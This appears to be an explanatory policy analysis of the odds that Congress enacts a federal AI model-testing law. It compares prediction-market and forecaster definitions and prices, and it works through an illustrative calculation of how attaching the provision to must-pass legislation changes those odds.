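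Few federal AI bills have become law so far. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law concerns the publication of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and does not address the testing of frontier models.

Even a bill that gets well beyond committee can fail. The CLARITY Act, which would set rules for crypto markets, passed the House 294–134 in July 2025, and the Senate Banking Committee reported its own version in June 2026 (Frances, 2026, *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*). The Trump administration lobbied senators for it. The bill then failed a cloture vote 49–50 in September (CoinGape, *Polymarket Prices Democrats at 92% to Flip the House as Midterms Loom*). No AI testing bill has yet had a House vote, White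 House backing or an industry campaign as large as the one for crypto.

Must-pass bills make these rates misleading. Congress enacted the cyber incident reporting duty as part of a spending package, so a simple count of laws includes the package but treats the separate reporting bills as failures. A bill's own progress may matter less than whether a few party leaders agree to attach its text to another bill. For example, leaders have agreed to put three of the chip export bills into this year's defense bill.

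### What the forecasts measure

Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. The main questions on federal AI law use quite different definitions, but a bill that only makes CAISI permanent would not count under any of them.

Polymarket asks whether an AI safety bill will become law by 31 December 2026. The rules, reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, require a signed law with at least one of four provisions:

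- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems or models
- limits on how developers can train AI systems
- limits on using AI in certain applications
- a requirement for human oversight or involvement in a system's operation

A duty to submit models for testing isn't on the list, but it might count if developers could not release a model without taking part, as under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A law that let officials block models might also count, though traders could dispute whether the law itself forbids a release or only allows an official to forbid it.

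Kalshi's contract requires a bill that imposes restrictions on AI by 1 January 2027. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) gave three examples for the previous year's version: banning large language models, limiting how developers train them, or limiting how people use them. Kalshi's terms also count a ban on exporting AI software to particular countries. The chip bills in the defense package restrict hardware, so they probably wouldn't qualify.

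Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete on accuracy, not for money, has a broader question. Under its criteria, reproduced in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, any federal law or executive order in 2026 counts if it imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private AI developer or deployer. Risk assessments, safety evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment qualify. Trump's June order imposed no requirement, so it shouldn't count.

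An older Metaculus question is whether a law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. The forecast is from Metaculus' *Will community prediction rise for AI safety checks mandated* (2025). The other figures in the table come from ClearMarket's page on Polymarket, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

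| Question | Forecast | Money or people involved | Forms of enactment that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, by 31 December 2026 | 9% on 3 June 2026 | $99,437 traded | Power to block a release, perhaps; compulsory testing only if it is a condition of release |
| Kalshi, by 1 January 2027 | 17% on 3 June 2026 | About $7,100 traded | Power to block a release, perhaps; compulsory testing only if it limits use or release |
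| Metaculus, before 1 January 2027 | 21% on 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Compulsory testing, private audits, and restrictions on release |
| Metaculus, before 20 January 2029 | 35% in August 2025 | Not a money market | Compulsory testing; private audits, perhaps |

If Trump signed H.R. 9363 this month, it would not count toward any of the four questions, because the bill requires nothing of developers. People who quote these forecasts as the chance of "an AI testing law" therefore leave out voluntary testing, the version with the least opposition.

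The numbers are also old. The two market prices date from the day after Trump's executive order and the day before the first draft of the Great American AI Act. They predate the Hugging Face breach and the Democratic victory in November. The 2026 Metaculus forecast came after the breach but before the companies' September calls for regulation. With less than four weeks left in the year and no testing bill on the floor of either chamber, forecasts for 2026 should now be far lower. In December 2025 the equivalent Kalshi contract traded at 1 cent, and the consensus on a similar question in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 1%. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's version for that year resolved "No".

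Both market prices reflect little trading. Polymarket's contract had drawn 597 traders by June, according to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and only $31 had changed hands on Kalshi's in the previous 24 hours. One person with a few hundred dollars could have moved Kalshi's price.

Prices in busier markets can also be wrong. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a watchdog group's analysis of Kalshi's odds in 645 primary elections. In the competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied. If the same error applied to AI legislation, a 9% price would correspond to a probability of nearly 12%. But a long shot can also be overpriced, because traders have little incentive to bet against it when doing so ties up 91 cents for months to earn 9 cents.

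Experts have also been pessimistic. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, based on a three-round survey of 24 American specialists in January and February 2025, concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. Participants grew more skeptical over the three rounds. But they answered before any of the current bills existed and before company leaders asked for a mandate. After the November election, Crowell & Moring saw possible openings for bipartisan laws but considered their scope and timing uncertain.

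### Multiplying the chances

A rough calculation shows which obstacles matter most for a bill requiring federal testing in the 2027–28 Congress. The bill needs an agreed text, enough votes in the Senate, and then the president's signature or a successful veto override. The calculation leaves out the House because Democrats will have a comfortable majority there and would presumably support a text their own negotiators had accepted.

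The inputs below are illustrative. They are guesses chosen to show the method, not estimates taken from a market or a survey.

- Negotiators agree on a text: 40%. They would have to settle who runs the tests and whether states can go further. The second of those questions also divided the two chambers over recombinant DNA.
- The Senate passes it, if there is a text: 50%. Democrats need four Republicans to end debate.
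- Trump signs it or Congress overrides him, if it passes: 20%. He has refused every compulsory scheme so far, and an override needs 11 Republican senators.

Each chance is estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded, so the overall chance is their product: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. If the last figure were 80%, perhaps because the bill also overrode state laws, the result would be 16%, and at 10% it would be 2%.

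Leaders might attach the agreed text to a defense or spending bill, which is much more likely to pass and which a president has more reason to sign. If such a bill has a 90% chance of passing the Senate and a 90% chance of becoming law once it reaches the president, the combined chance is 81%. If leaders attach the text a quarter of the time and otherwise try a standalone bill, the total chance of enactment is 0.4 × (0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.2), or about 11%.

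| Chance that a standalone bill is signed or survives a veto | No must-pass bill | 25% chance of a must-pass bill | 50% chance of a must-pass bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% | 4% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| 80% | 16% | 20% | 24% |

If a must-pass bill can't carry the testing provision, doubling the chance that Trump signs a standalone bill doubles the chance of a law. If there is an even chance that a must-pass bill carries it, his view of the standalone bill hardly matters. But the bottom left and top right of the table are less realistic than the rest, because the two chances are linked. Leaders who expect Trump to fight a testing provision will be reluctant to put it in the defense bill, which he can also threaten to veto. If he would sign the standalone bill, he would also be less likely to object to attaching the provision.

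The steps affect each other in other ways. A bill mild enough for Cruz and Cantwell to agree on would also be easier for Trump to sign, so 20% may be too low for a bill that has already passed the Senate. Estimating the probability of each step for today's toughest bill, then multiplying, will produce a forecast that is too low.

The same method gives a different result for a bill that only makes CAISI permanent. With illustrative chances of 80% for an agreed text, 60% for Senate passage and 80% for a signature, the bill has about a 38% chance of becoming law. Attaching it to a must-pass bill that raised the chance of Senate passage to 90% would bring the total to 58%. If Trump carried out his threat to veto whatever a Democratic Congress sent him, and the chance of a signature fell to 20%, the standalone bill's chance would drop to about 10%. Waiting until January is therefore risky for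 supporters of H.R. 9363, even though the next Congress will be friendlier to it.
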